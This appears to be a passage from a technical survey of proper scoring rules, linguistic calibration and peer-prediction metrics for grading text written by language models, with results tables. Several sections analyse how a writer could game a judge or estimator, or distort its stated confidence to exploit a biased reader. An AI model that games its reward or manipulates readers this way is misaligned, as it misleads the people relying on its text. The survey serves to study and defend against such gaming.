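| Chance of a comment from the instructor that makes speaking up worthwhile for a certain student | Any | Over 50% |

The oracle can also erase doubts a student has expressed. Lu and colleagues prompt the model to pick a side even if the review only partially supports it, and to "Avoid selecting 'Neither' whenever possible". A student who writes that the base case "looks fine, though I didn't check it" will probably get the same mark as one who verified every line.

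A developer could keep expressions of doubt in the text by publishing a list of phrases and the probabilities they stand for, such as 0.7 for "likely" and 0.9 for "almost certainly". Under the Brier score, students would get the best expected score by choosing the phrase whose probability is closest to their credence. The list would specify which phrase is truthful for each credence, which ordinary prose doesn't do, but the students would have to learn it and the oracle would have to apply it consistently.

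### Fitting the rule to an instructor's judgment

Choosing the questions beforehand allows their weights to be set beforehand too. Lu and colleagues estimate the weights from the instructor's scores for earlier reviews and call the result the Aligned Scoring Rule.

For each point, the rule has six scores, one for each of the student's three possible answers when the instructor agrees and one for each when the instructor disagrees. The fitting procedure adds up the scores over all the points and minimizes the squared difference from the instructor's score for the whole review. It does this under three conditions:

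- Whichever side the instructor takes, the matching answer earns at least as much as the other two.
- At the baseline, silence earns at least as much on average as "agree" or "disagree".
- The total stays between 0 and 1, with the instructor's scores rescaled to the same range.

The first two conditions make the rule proper under the know-it-or-not assumption. All three are linear inequalities in the scores, and the squared error is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. Lu and colleagues solve the problem by gradient descent.

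The conditions matter because the instructor's own scores are not proper. A long list of criticisms may impress an instructor, and a model trained to imitate that instructor would reward students for inventing criticisms. The fitting procedure instead finds the proper rule of this form closest to the instructor's scores.

The fitted scores also show which points influenced the instructor. If a point mattered, its scores depend strongly on the student's answer. If it didn't, they depend almost entirely on the instructor's verdict, which the student can't change. On an assignment about asymptotic analysis, which compares how fast functions grow, the points about correctness mostly mattered more than points such as "submission well-structured", which had little effect. Students then have little reason to think carefully about structure, since an honest answer scores hardly higher than a careless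 one.

Fitting the six scores weakens the protection against oracle errors. The scores may lack the symmetry of the V-shaped rule, so a student who expects the oracle to misread some answers may score better by staying silent, as in the Brier example. The result about students with no information still holds, because it depends only on the condition on silence.

### Results on peer reviews

Lu and colleagues tested the rules on data from two undergraduate algorithms classes. One class had 276 reviews by 23 students across 12 assignments, and the other had 240 reviews by 24 students across 10. The instructor had also reviewed the same submissions and scored each student review from 0 to 10. The table compares the rules' scores with the instructor's. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship.

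| Method | Mean squared error | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned Scoring Rule | 1.73 | 0.717 | 0.622 |
| Same score for every review | 3.74 | – | – |
| Average of V-shaped scores | 9.54 | 0.294 | 0.301 |
| V-shaped score on the best point only | 18.36 | 0.213 | 0.207 |

The V-shaped rules have larger errors than a constant score partly because nobody fitted them to the instructor's scale, so correlation is the fairer comparison. But even by correlation, the average V-shaped score reflects little of what the instructor valued in a review. Honesty is optimal for each question under any proper rule, but proper rules can differ widely in how they rank honest reviews.

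Wu and Hartline had also found that the average agreed with the instructor better than the other rules they tried. They computed their rank correlations from each student's average score over a whole class, which smooths out much of the noise in individual reviews, so those correlations aren't comparable with the figures here.

A model judge that graded the reviews directly gave scores that had a correlation of 0.554 with the instructor's, well above the V-shaped average but below the Aligned Scoring Rule. However, the judge used only a written rubric, while the Aligned Scoring Rule was trained on the instructor's scores.

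The figure of 0.717 may be too optimistic. Each assignment has its own list of ten to twelve points, so the procedure fits 60 to 72 scores per assignment to only about 23 reviews. The conditions restrict the choice of scores considerably, but that many scores can still fit the noise in a small sample. Lu and colleagues don't describe a separate set of test reviews. They report that a straight line predicting the instructor's score from the fitted one is almost exactly the identity, but this adds little, since minimizing squared error tends to produce such a line on the data used for the fit.

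They also fitted the rule to the model judge's scores instead of the instructor's, and its scores had a correlation of 0.705 with the judge's. An instructor with no time to score reviews could therefore use a judge that students could manipulate to fit a rule that they can't gain by manipulating, under the stated assumptions. The rule would reflect the judge's criteria for what matters, which only partly match the instructor's.

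### Outside the list

A review gets no credit for anything the list doesn't cover. The prompt for grouping the statements allows a new point only if at least two opinions fit it, and excludes any opinion that fits no point. A mistake that appears in only one submission may therefore never become a question, although pointing it out could be the most useful thing a reviewer does for that student.

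False statements outside the list also go unpenalized. A writer can answer all twelve questions honestly in a review and then cite a theorem that doesn't exist without lowering the score. A rule that scores whatever claims the writer chooses to make can penalize the invented theorem, but it also rewards easy claims. A developer could combine the two by using the listed questions to score whether the text tells readers what they need, and checking the remaining claims only for errors.

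The list also makes the score depend on the instructor's opinion. Suppose the instructor finds 80% of proofs correct. A student is certain that a particular proof contains a subtle error, but thinks there is a 90% chance the instructor will miss it and call the proof correct. Under the V-shaped rule, the student expects the highest score from also calling the proof correct, because 90% is above the 80% baseline.

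Many writing tasks lack the comparable texts and expert reviews that peer grading provides. Each assignment in the data has six to eight submissions that share the same questions, and the method gets its baselines from these submissions. An instructor has also written a reliable review of each submission. A report on a newly discovered drug may have no comparable reports and no expert text to check it against. A developer could write the questions by hand and use a model to estimate the baselines, but someone would still have to find the answers.

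Spot checks reduce that work. If students don't know which submissions the instructor will review, they have the same reason to be honest about all of them, but the expected reward for effort shrinks in proportion to the share checked. At a baseline of 0.2, settling a question is worth 0.2 points if the instructor reviews every submission and 0.02 if the instructor reviews one in ten. The instructor could make up the difference by counting each checked review ten times as much, but a student's grade would then depend heavily on a few reviews.

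## Scoring the forecasts a reader makes from a text

A language oracle that sorts every review into "agree", "disagree" or silence loses most of what a hedge conveys. A reader who sees the base case described as "probably fine" can recover more of it by estimating the probability that the base case is correct. A scoring rule can then score that estimate, and the text receives the same score.

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method on this idea. A language model writes a passage, and a reader, either a person or another model, uses it to forecast the answer to a related question. The passage's score is the log score of that forecast. The writer can express doubt in any wording, and nobody has to split the passage into claims.

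### Calibration relative to a reader

Let z be the passage, x a question and y its right answer. The reader is a function f that takes the question and the passage and returns a probability for each possible answer. Band and colleagues call a model linguistically calibrated with respect to a reader if that reader's forecasts f(x, z) are calibrated. In the strongest version, across all the questions for which the reader forecasts a given distribution, the right answers y follow that distribution. A weaker version, confidence calibration, applies only to the reader's top answer. For example, top answers that the reader gives a 70% probability should be right 70% of the time.

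The definition applies to a writer and a reader together, so the same passages can be calibrated for a doctor who takes "likely" to mean 75% and miscalibrated for a patient who takes it to mean 95%.

Band and colleagues justify the definition by its effect on decisions. Suppose a reader loses nothing for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and β for saying "I don't know". A reader with confidence c has an expected loss of 1 − c from answering, and so should answer when c is above 1 − β. Zhao and colleagues proved that if the forecasts are confidence-calibrated, no other threshold gives a lower average loss, and readers can work out their average loss in advance. The passages may still be uninformative.

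### What strict properness implies

The theory assumes that once the question is fixed, the answer doesn't depend on the prompt or the passage. The passage therefore can't change the answer, and the question must include everything in the prompt that bears on the answer. Trivia questions meet both requirements. In the paper's example, a doctor requests a clinical note and later asks, "What is the correct diagnosis of the patient?" This example meets the second requirement only if the question identifies the patient.

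Since the log score is strictly proper, the expected reward is highest only when the reader's forecast equals the true distribution of answers to the question. For a trivia question, that means 100% on the right answer, which a writer can only achieve by knowing it. A writer with limited knowledge has credences p_y in the possible answers, and expects a passage to score

Σ p_y ln f(x, z)_y.

Under the logarithmic score, the writer's expected score is highest when the reader's forecast matches the writer's credences. If no passage produces an exact match, the best one brings the forecast as close as possible to those credences in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Properness therefore applies to the reader's forecast, and whether the passage is honest depends on how the reader interprets it.

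The log score needs no bonus for correctness here, because the question determines the event being scored. A writer who leads the reader away from the right answer receives a very low score.

The score also covers what a passage implies. A leaflet may list ten mild side effects accurately but leave out strokes. A reader who concludes from it that strokes are no concern will forecast badly on questions about them.

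### Training the writer

Band and colleagues started with TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with answers. A language model turned each question into an open-ended prompt asking for a paragraph on the topic. One prompt is about a classic novel whose young hero hides in an apple barrel aboard a ship, and the answer is *Treasure Island*.

The first stage, summary distillation, taught the writer to express doubt. For each of 10,000 prompts, the researchers sampled eight paragraphs from Llama 2 7B, an open language model. Claude 2, a larger model, merged them into one paragraph whose confidence statements reflected how often each claim appeared. If six of the eight paragraphs named *Treasure Island*, for example, the summary might give that answer 75% confidence. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on these summaries.

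The second stage was reinforcement learning on 40,000 more questions, with the log score as the reward. Asking Claude for every forecast would have been too expensive, so the researchers trained two smaller models to imitate its forecasts. One lists the answers proposed in the passage, and the other gives each answer a probability.

Because the second model assigns each answer a probability separately, the probabilities may not add up to 1. A writer could then gain by making several rival answers all look certain. To prevent this, the reward subtracts λ times the distance between the total and 1. Multiplying probabilities that sum to 1 by s raises the log score by ln s but adds a penalty of λ|s − 1|. When λ is above 1, the penalty outweighs any gain, which makes the reward strictly proper again. The experiments used λ = 5.

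### Results with model and human readers

The main comparison was with a version of the same Llama model trained with reinforcement learning to include the right answer in its paragraphs, with no reward for expressing doubt. The table calls it the factuality model. Claude 2 was the reader in every row except the second. For biographies, Claude split each text into claims, checked them against Wikipedia and assigned each a confidence based on the wording.

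| Test | Accuracy: factuality model | Accuracy: linguistic calibration | Calibration error: factuality model | Calibration error: after distillation | Calibration error: after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.3% | 64.7% | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6% | 60.1% | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Jeopardy (quiz questions) | 64.1% | 65.7% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
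| SciQ (school and college science) | 56.1% | 56.9% | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| BioASQ (biomedical research) | 38.0% | 38.9% | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Biographies, by claim | 39.9% | 46.8% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Calibration improved on every test, with no loss of accuracy. The factuality model's calibration errors are large partly because its texts state no confidence. The researchers set its confidence to 100%, which makes its calibration error equal to its error rate. GPT-4, a much stronger model, is a fairer comparison. When asked to state its uncertainty on TriviaQA, it had a calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.11 for the small trained model, although GPT-4 was right far more often (77.7%).

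Transfer weakened as the questions moved away from trivia. Readers were probably still badly overconfident on biomedical questions, given an error of 0.34 at 39% accuracy. Band and colleagues suggest that accuracy was higher on biographies because the claims were vaguer and so easier to get right.

The human test shows that people can find the confidences stated in a passage, but not that they believe those confidences or make better decisions with them. The researchers told readers to interpret the text literally and ignore what they already knew, and selected them by how well they handled unambiguous examples. Even so, the correlation between the confidences people and Claude inferred from the final model's passages was only 0.63.

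### Questions that nobody samples

Band and colleagues also asked the trained model for a paragraph about the periods when most plants do not grow continuously. The passage correctly calls them dormant periods and gives a 50% chance that dormancy lasts several months and a 50% chance that it lasts several years. The evaluation question covers only the name, so this odd forecast does not lower the score.

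The expected reward averages the reader's score over the questions that might come up. It gives the writer no incentive to be honest or informative about questions that are never sampled, and only a weak incentive for rare ones. The training prompts make this worse because each rewords the single question that determines the reward, so the writer can tell which sentence will affect the score.

The biography results suggest that the training still had some effect on other claims, but reinforcement learning lowered the calibration error by only about an eighth on biographies, compared with about a third on TriviaQA. Most of the improvement on biographies came before reinforcement learning, from the summaries, which gave confidences for claims throughout the text.

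A writer who doesn't know which question is coming has a broader incentive. Suppose readers give 50% to a drug relieving headaches and 2% to it doubling the risk of stroke, and the writer's credences are 95% and 90%. Moving the reader's forecast to the writer's credence raises the expected log score by 0.49 on the headache question and by 3.20 on the stroke question. If there is room for only one statement, the writer should choose the warning unless the stroke question is less than about 15% as likely to come up. The reader's existing beliefs act as the baseline that claim-level scoring has to get from somewhere else. (Band and colleagues gave this up when they told readers to ignore their background knowledge.)

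Other reader-based rewards also depend on the choice of questions. *From General to Targeted Rewards* (2025) rewards a long text by the share of questions that a reader model answers correctly from it. This reward uses no probabilities, so the writer gains by leading the reader to its best guess and has no incentive to express uncertainty. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) compares simulated readers' accuracy before and after they read a science news article. This accounts for questions they could already answer, but the measure suits facts covered by its fixed questions.

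### Replacing the simulated reader with people's decisions

In the closest successor, *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained their reader on human choices. They asked volunteers to judge whether short texts came from a person or an AI model. Each text came with hints from a language model about what to look for, but no verdict. Over 21,263 decisions, the volunteers were right only 51.3% of the time.

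The researchers trained a simulator on these decisions to predict how likely people were to choose each answer after reading a text and hints. They then trained Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, to write hints. Its reward was 1 plus the logarithm of the predicted probability of a correct decision, with a minimum of −5. In a randomized experiment with 693 new participants, estimated accuracy was 63.7% with these hints and 55.1% with hints from the same procedure using a language model's decisions in place of human ones.

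This supports using human data to build the reader. A language model asked to play the part of a participant was right 76.4% of the time, so it was a poor guide to which hints help people who can't already tell. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites a similar general result from SimBench, a collection of 20 datasets on which the best models scored 40.8 out of 100 at reproducing the responses of groups of people.

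A logarithmic reward can lead to fewer correct decisions than rewarding the probability of a correct decision directly. Suppose the writer's credence that a text is AI-generated is 0.7. Its expected log reward is highest when 70% of readers call the text AI-generated, and on average 58% of their decisions are then right. If every reader called it AI-generated, 70% would be right on average. Shu and colleagues correctly point out that the logarithm preserves the ranking of explanations for a text whose origin is known, but the writer has to choose its hints without knowing the origin. They leave a comparison of the two rewards to future work.

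Readers also interpret the same hedge differently. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) represents a hedge as a distribution over the probabilities that different readers take from it. Suppose half the audience reads "likely" as 60% and half as 90%. For a credence of 0.75, "likely" then lowers the expected log score by 0.07 compared with "75%", assuming everyone reads the number the same way. A writer trained on many readers therefore has a reason to prefer expressions that readers interpret the same way.

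One method estimates the confidence that a response conveys, corrects it using past accuracy, and has a model rewrite the response with hedges that match the corrected value. The reported improvements in calibration are as high as 58%. However, language models judged how much confidence each hedge conveys, so the results may not hold for human readers.

They also propose a new loss, Faithfulness Divergence, which measures how much readers' beliefs must change once they learn whether the answer was right. It would make a poor reward because it isn't proper. When readers agree closely and perceive an average probability of μ, the loss is about (1 − μ)/(2μ) for a right answer and μ/(2(1 − μ)) for a wrong one. A writer with a credence of 0.9 would then minimize the expected loss by leading readers to μ = 0.75. The loss also falls to zero as readers stop agreeing, so the writer could reduce it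 by being ambiguous.

### Correcting for a biased reader

Suppose a reader halves every probability stated in a text. A writer with a credence of 0.4 in some event gets the best expected score by writing "80%", twice their actual credence, because the reader then forecasts 0.4. An honest "40%" would lead the reader to forecast 0.2 and lower the expected log score from −0.67 to −0.78.

No statement that the event will happen can raise this reader's forecast above 0.5. But if the reader also halves statements that it won't happen, a writer who thinks the event is likely, with a credence of 0.7, does best to call it unlikely by writing that there is a 60% chance that it won't happen. The reader halves this to 30% and forecasts 0.7.

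Experience won't correct a reader who halves this writer's probabilities, because the events the writer calls 80% likely happen 40% of the time. The two have in effect agreed that "80%" means 40%, which will mislead a newcomer who takes the number literally. If half the audience halves the number and half takes it literally, a writer whose credence is 0.4 does best to report "50%". One group then forecasts 0.25 and the other 0.5, so neither is accurate.

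Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested such a correction on people in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants answered two-option questions, such as which period a painting came from, then saw advice with a stated confidence and could revise their answers. The advice was really the average answer of earlier participants, and it was roughly calibrated. People in the first round changed their answers only about half the time. The researchers used these responses to model how people use advice, then chose the distortion of the stated confidence that minimized the log loss of people's final answers, which is also the objective in linguistic calibration. The chosen distortion exaggerated the advice's confidence.

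Among British participants, who had no part in fitting the correction, final accuracy on two tasks was 5.2 points higher with exaggerated advice than with the original. But the advice on these tasks was right about 90% of the time, while unaided people in the first round were right 64% and 71% of the time. Anything that made people follow the advice more was therefore likely to help. In simulations, the gain shrank from 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate to 0.7 points when it was 75% accurate. The experiments also didn't test whether people would adapt over time. Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that "the AI can mislead the user" and say that the method isn't suitable for practical use.

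### Accurate belief or sincere assertion

One view is that the reader's belief is the right target for scoring. Prose has no fixed mapping from credences to sentences, but readers supply one when they interpret the words. If nearly everyone takes "likely" to mean 75%, it is a truthful word for a credence of 0.75. A doctor who says "rare" knowing that the patient will hear "never" has not informed the patient well, even if the doctor is sincere. Choosing words for their effect on the reader is a normal part of explaining clearly. The experiments with advice and hints also suggest that people can make better decisions when developers optimize the advice and hints for those decisions.

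The other view is that a writer should assert only what it believes, in the ordinary sense of the words. Texts get copied, quoted and read by people the writer never modelled. Anyone can check whether events called 80% likely happen 80% of the time, but checking a text written for a biased reader requires a model of that reader. Readers also combine sources. Someone who hears "80%" from this writer and "40%" from another will think that they disagree, even if both have a credence of 0.4. Finally, correcting for bias trains a model to predict and use people's weaknesses, and that skill would work equally well for a developer who wanted readers to believe something false. (Economists study a related problem, in which a sender selects evidence to sway an evaluator.)

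The two targets coincide for a literal reader, whose forecast repeats the confidence stated in the text. With such a reader, only the honest number gives the best expected score. Band and colleagues trained their writer with literal readers and told their human readers to read literally too, so their results can't be used to decide between the two views. But a literal reader's forecast may differ from what people come to believe.

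A developer could keep the literal reader for training and address real readers' biases openly, for instance by publishing what each hedge means and how often past statements at each confidence level were right. Adjusting the stated confidence is easier to defend for a tool with one known user, such as an alarm that a nurse habitually discounts, particularly if the nurse has agreed. The case for sincere assertion is stronger for a text that anyone may read or quote.

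## Scoring a text against other texts

Nobody ever learns the right answer to some questions, such as whether a restaurant is worth a visit or a paper's idea is important, so a reader's forecasts about them have no outcome label. But there is often a second text on the same item, such as another customer's review. Economists use the term peer prediction for scoring one person's report using another's. In the original version, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published in 2005, the scorer turns each report into a forecast of a peer's report and pays the log score of that forecast. Peer prediction can use a reference text of ordinary quality, whereas ElicitationGPT needs a reliable review from an instructor.

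### Information instead of agreement

Paying people for agreeing with each other does not reliably reward honest work. Suppose 90% of papers are sound, and each reviewer independently judges 80% of papers correctly. Two honest reviewers then agree 68% of the time. A reviewer who calls every paper sound without reading it agrees with an honest one 74% of the time, and so earns more.

Mutual information avoids this problem by measuring how much one text helps to predict another. For a report X and a reference text Y, it is

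I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) ln [p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of texts. The ratio compares how often two texts occur together on the same item with how often they would occur together if they were about unrelated items. In the example, an honest review carries 0.013 nats of information about the other review, while "sound" every time carries none.

Mutual information also equals the expected log score of the best forecast of Y from X, minus that of the best forecast made without X. Like claim-level scoring, it therefore rewards improvement over a baseline, with the reference text as the outcome.

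Its main attraction is the data-processing inequality. Let σ be any way of altering a report, possibly at random, that uses no further knowledge of the item or the reference. Then

I(σ(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

This is because anyone who has the original report can make the alteration themselves, so they can make every forecast that the altered version allows. The table shows some alterations to the same reviewers' reports, now assuming that half of all papers are sound.

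| What the reviewer submits | Agreement with the reference | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The honest verdict | 68% | 0.066 |
| A coin flip in place of a quarter of the verdicts | 63.5% | 0.037 |
| "Sound" every time | 50% | 0 |
| The opposite of every verdict | 32% | 0.066 |

Reversing every verdict loses nothing, because a reader who knew of the habit could reverse them back.

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, proposed paying people according to the mutual information between their reports and a peer's. If each person answers many similar questions, honesty gives the highest expected payment whatever the others do. With multiple-choice answers, the scorer can estimate the necessary probabilities by counting. Long texts almost never repeat, so the methods that follow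 use a language model to estimate them.

### Predicting the reference text

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, put one review in a language model's prompt and measured the probability that the model then gave to another review of the same item. The score, which they call the generative peer prediction mechanism (GPPM), is

ln P(y | x),

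where x is the review under evaluation, y is the reference and P is the model's probability. The language model plays the part of the reader in linguistic calibration, except that it forecasts a whole review instead of the answer to a question.

The guarantee assumes that, after an honest report, the model's forecast is within ε of the true distribution of reference texts in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the paper calls a strong assumption. It also assumes that the two reviewers share a common prior and that the reference reviewer did the work and reported honestly. Under these assumptions, no dishonest report can gain more than ε in expected score over an honest one. The forecast after an honest report scores at most ε below the true distribution in expectation, and because the log score is proper, no forecast can score above the true distribution in expectation.

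Two reviews can also predict each other for superficial reasons, such as a similar style. Lu and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 rewrite reviews in a standard format before scoring them. In a second version, GSPPM, they added the paper's abstract to the prompt so that repeating it adds little to a review's score. The idea of discounting easily obtained information comes from *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018), also by Kong and Schoenebeck.

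They tested both versions on reviews from ICLR 2020, a machine-learning conference. Replacing a human review with one by GPT-4 lowered the GPPM score by 2.9 points on average, and using GPT-3.5 instead lowered it by 10.0. With the abstract in the prompt, the drops were 5.4 and 9.2. Single scores were very noisy, though. The 2.9-point drop had a standard deviation of 20.5, and the differences were roughly bell-shaped, so GPT-4's review would have outscored the human one about 44% of the time, or about 36% with the abstract. Such a score can motivate a reviewer who cares about the average over many papers, but it is a poor way to grade one review.

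GEM, the generative estimator for mutual information, subtracts the probability that the reference had without the report:

ln P(y | x) − ln P(y).

If a reference has a log probability of −300 on its own and −288 when the model is given the report, the report scores 12. The average of this difference estimates the mutual information between report and reference. Subtracting the reference's own log probability, ln P(y), doesn't change the reporter's incentives, since the reporter can't affect it, but it makes scores easier to compare when some references are harder to predict than others.

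Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, compared GEM scores with an instructor's grades for about 180 student reviews of project proposals. The rank correlation with the grades was 0.43 for GEM, 0.48 for a version of GEM that conditions on an abstract, and 0.54 for GPT-4o acting as a judge. GPT-4o did worse on fictitious conference reviews that another model had written from the abstract alone. It scored them 0.72 standard deviations above the human reviews they replaced, while the version of GEM that conditions on the abstract scored them 0.57 below.

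The choice of background text also affected how models compared with people. Several large models scored higher than the average human reviewer on GEM, even with the abstract in the prompt. When the prompt also included a summary of the strengths and weaknesses that the paper's authors had stated, the human reviewers scored higher. The models had probably gained some of their advantage by repeating the authors' points.

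### Recognizing a shared source

GPPM's main version and GEM need token probabilities, which many companies don't provide. TVD-MI, the method in Robertson and Koyejo's *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025), needs only a yes or no from a language model critic on whether two reports come from the same source. Real pairs contain reports on the same item, while mixed pairs contain reports on different items and serve as a control. The score is the share of real pairs the critic labels as matches, minus the same share for mixed pairs. If the critic labels 90% of real pairs and 20% of mixed pairs as matches, the score is 0.7. If the reports are so generic that it labels every pair as a match, the score is 0.

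With the best possible critic, this difference equals the total-variation mutual information,

½ Σ |p(x, y) − p(x)p(y)|,

which also obeys the data-processing inequality and always lies between 0 and 1. In the earlier table it would be 0.18 for the honest reviewer and 0.135 for the one who sometimes flips a coin. The best critic says yes whenever a pair is more likely to come from one item than from two, and it doesn't need to know how much more likely. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) proves that, up to a constant factor, total variation is the only measure in its family (the f-divergences) with a bounded yes/no critic of this kind. A worse critic gives a lower average score, never a higher one.

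Robertson and Koyejo also prefer total variation because a bounded quantity is easier to certify. A method that relies only on how often texts recur in a sample of N pairs can't reliably certify more than ln(2kN²) nats of ordinary mutual information, where 1/k is the allowed chance of failure. With 1,000 pairs and k = 20, the limit is about 17.5 nats, and each further nat requires about 65% more pairs. The corresponding limit for total variation is almost 1, its maximum. This worst-case result has little bearing on GEM and TVD-MI in practice, because both use models that read the texts.

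In the experiments, GPT-4o-mini wrote translations, summaries and paper reviews under about 30 different instructions, some faithful and some manipulative or lazy. The same model also served as the critic. Across ten datasets, TVD-MI scored a pair of faithful reports above a pair with one faithful and one problematic report about 73% of the time. A judge based on the same model reached only 66%, even though it had access to the source and many comparisons per report. On paper reviews, TVD-MI reached only 54%, barely better than chance. A judge without the source did even worse on these, rating the problematic reviews 1.7 standard deviations above the good ones.

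### The 2026 comparison

Each of these papers used its own datasets and attacks. In August 2026, Xu and colleagues compared the methods on the same seven datasets (three of peer reviews, two of summaries and two of answers to questions). They degraded some texts, for instance by deleting every other sentence, reversing the verdict, or rewriting a review from the abstract alone. A good method should give the degraded texts lower scores. They also tried to raise scores without adding information, for instance by inserting filler sentences, rephrasing, or making opinions more favourable or more extreme.

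Twelve ways of estimating mutual information were tried, and the best three were tested further. One, which was new, splits each reference into statements and has a language model decide whether the report supports each one. The score is the share of supported statements in references on the same item, minus the share in references on other items. A report that supports six of ten statements in its own reference and one of ten in an unrelated one scores 0.5. Vague praise scores 0 if it supports three of ten statements in each. Only the references are split, so a writer can't raise the score by phrasing a report so that it would split into more claims.

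| Method | Rank correlation with human ratings: two sets of student reviews | Summaries | Medical answers | Degradations missed (of 37) | Manipulations that raised the score (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 0.46, 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 5 | 7 |
| TVD-MI | 0.29, 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 15 | 0 |
| Statement-level metric | 0.20, 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 3 | 0 |
| Judge: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.46, 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 5 | 20 |
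| Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.51, 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 4 | 18 |
| Judge: GPT-5-mini | 0.54, 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 5 | 19 |
| Judge: GPT-4o-mini | 0.49, 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 10 | 26 |

Model judges matched human ratings best on all four datasets that had human ratings, but most of the manipulations raised the scores they gave. Making a review more favourable raised GPT-4o-mini's scores by 1.1 to 1.7 standard deviations. Claude Haiku 4.5 was easy to manipulate as a judge, but when it answered the yes/no questions for TVD-MI and the statement-level metric, no manipulation raised those scores significantly. The protection against manipulation therefore came from how the researchers used the model.

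The zeros should be read with care, because a method passes a manipulation test if its score doesn't rise significantly, which makes it easier for a noisy method to pass. GEM failed the rephrasing test on ICLR 2026 reviews with a rise of only 0.07 standard deviations. TVD-MI's margin of error was usually about twice that, so the test could have missed a rise that small. TVD-MI also missed 15 degradations, which suggests that it often reacts weakly to any change. The statement-level metric's result is more convincing, because its margins of error were mostly below 0.1 and it caught 34 of the 37 degradations.

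Its three misses were all texts written from a headline, a question or similarly limited context. The judges did worse on these texts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated medical answers of this kind 1.18 standard deviations above the originals, while the mutual-information scores fell or barely changed.

A score can estimate a quantity with good properties and still perform poorly. One of the twelve methods uses token probabilities to calculate 1 + ln r(x, y) − r(x, y⁻), where r is the ratio in the definition of mutual information and y⁻ is an unrelated reference. On average this equals the mutual information if the ratios are right, but its correlations with human ratings of student reviews were −0.22 and −0.36. The last term is a likely cause, since one unrelated pair with an estimated ratio of 100 lowers the score by 100 points.

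### How much a manipulation can gain

The data-processing inequality applies to the true mutual information, while a writer is paid by the estimate. Suppose the average score S of a text is always within ε of its true information, whether or not someone has altered the text. For any alteration σ that adds no knowledge, Xu and colleagues derive

E[S(σ(X), Y)] ≤ I(σ(X); Y) + ε ≤ I(X; Y) + ε ≤ E[S(X, Y)] + 2ε.

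The middle step is the data-processing inequality. The other two steps allow for the score being too high on the altered text and too low on the original, so a manipulation gains at most 2ε on average. If ε were 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, a manipulation could gain up to 0.4, so the guarantee would be nearly useless.

The error may well be large for manipulated texts. The bound requires an estimate that is accurate for every text a writer might produce, but language models are trained mostly on ordinary writing. A writer who optimizes the score also searches for texts on which the estimate is too high. GPPM's version for models without token probabilities seems vulnerable to this because it adds up a language model's ratings, from −3 to 3, of how strongly the report supports each point in the reference. Any undeserved high rating directly raises the report's score.

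TVD-MI and the statement-level metric have a stronger guarantee. Their average score can't exceed the true information, however badly the critic performs, so the first ε disappears. Manipulating a text can then raise its average score by at most the amount by which the score underestimated the original text's information. The argument for GPPM shows that the same holds for GEM, because the subtracted term is the same for every report.

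The main risk for these methods is therefore underestimating ordinary texts, since a rewrite can reveal information that the estimator missed. This may explain why GEM failed the rephrasing test. The prompt allowed the model to reorganize the review, and Xu and colleagues suggest that this made the review easier to match with the reference. The underestimate can be large for a long text. A model that loses 0.02 nats per token compared with a perfect forecast loses 6 nats over 300 tokens, which is twice the average GPPM gap between human and GPT-4 reviews.

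Robertson and Koyejo found that four surface attacks on summaries raised raw TVD-MI scores by 0.03 to 0.11, although the smallest rise was within the margin of error. Two of the attacks inserted markers derived from the context, which may have added shared information. Alternating the case of letters raised the score by 0.07, even though it should add no shared information.

### Information without truth

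A reviewer who reverses every verdict has the same mutual information as an honest one, and a better formula can't fix this. Kong and Schoenebeck show that if the scorer has no prior knowledge of how people's opinions are distributed, no truthful mechanism can always pay more for honest reports than for consistently relabelled ones. The reports would look the same if 80% of papers seemed sound and everyone was honest, or if 80% seemed flawed and everyone said the opposite, so the payments would also be the same. For honesty to earn strictly more than reversal in both cases, reports that are 80% "sound" would have to earn both more and less than reports that are 80% "flawed".

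This result does not apply to a language model, which has prior knowledge of what English words usually mean. In the table's example, where a GPPM model predicts that reviewers agree 68% of the time, an honest report scores an average of 0.07 nats above the baseline and a reversed one 0.21 nats below it. But if the reference reviewers also reverse their verdicts, a reversed report scores 0.07 nats above the baseline. Sincerity therefore depends on a shared convention, because the score rewards reviewers for following whichever convention the references use.

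The score also depends on what the critic is asked. The TVD-MI critic judges whether two reviews describe the same paper, which has little to do with whether they agree about it. When Xu and colleagues reversed the verdicts in reviews, TVD-MI scores fell by 0.21 standard deviations on one set of student reviews and hardly changed on the other two peer-review datasets. The statement-level critic judges whether the report supports each statement, so reversing a verdict should lower its score. That score fell significantly on all three datasets, by 0.84 standard deviations on the first.

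Even a sincere report can earn points for errors it shares with the reference. Suppose two models have learned the same false date from the same website. The evaluator gives this date a 1% chance of appearing in the reference before reading the first model's report and a 60% chance afterwards. If the reference contains the date, the report gains ln 60, or about 4.1 nats. A true statement that already had a 50% chance of appearing can gain at most ln 2, or about 0.7 nats.

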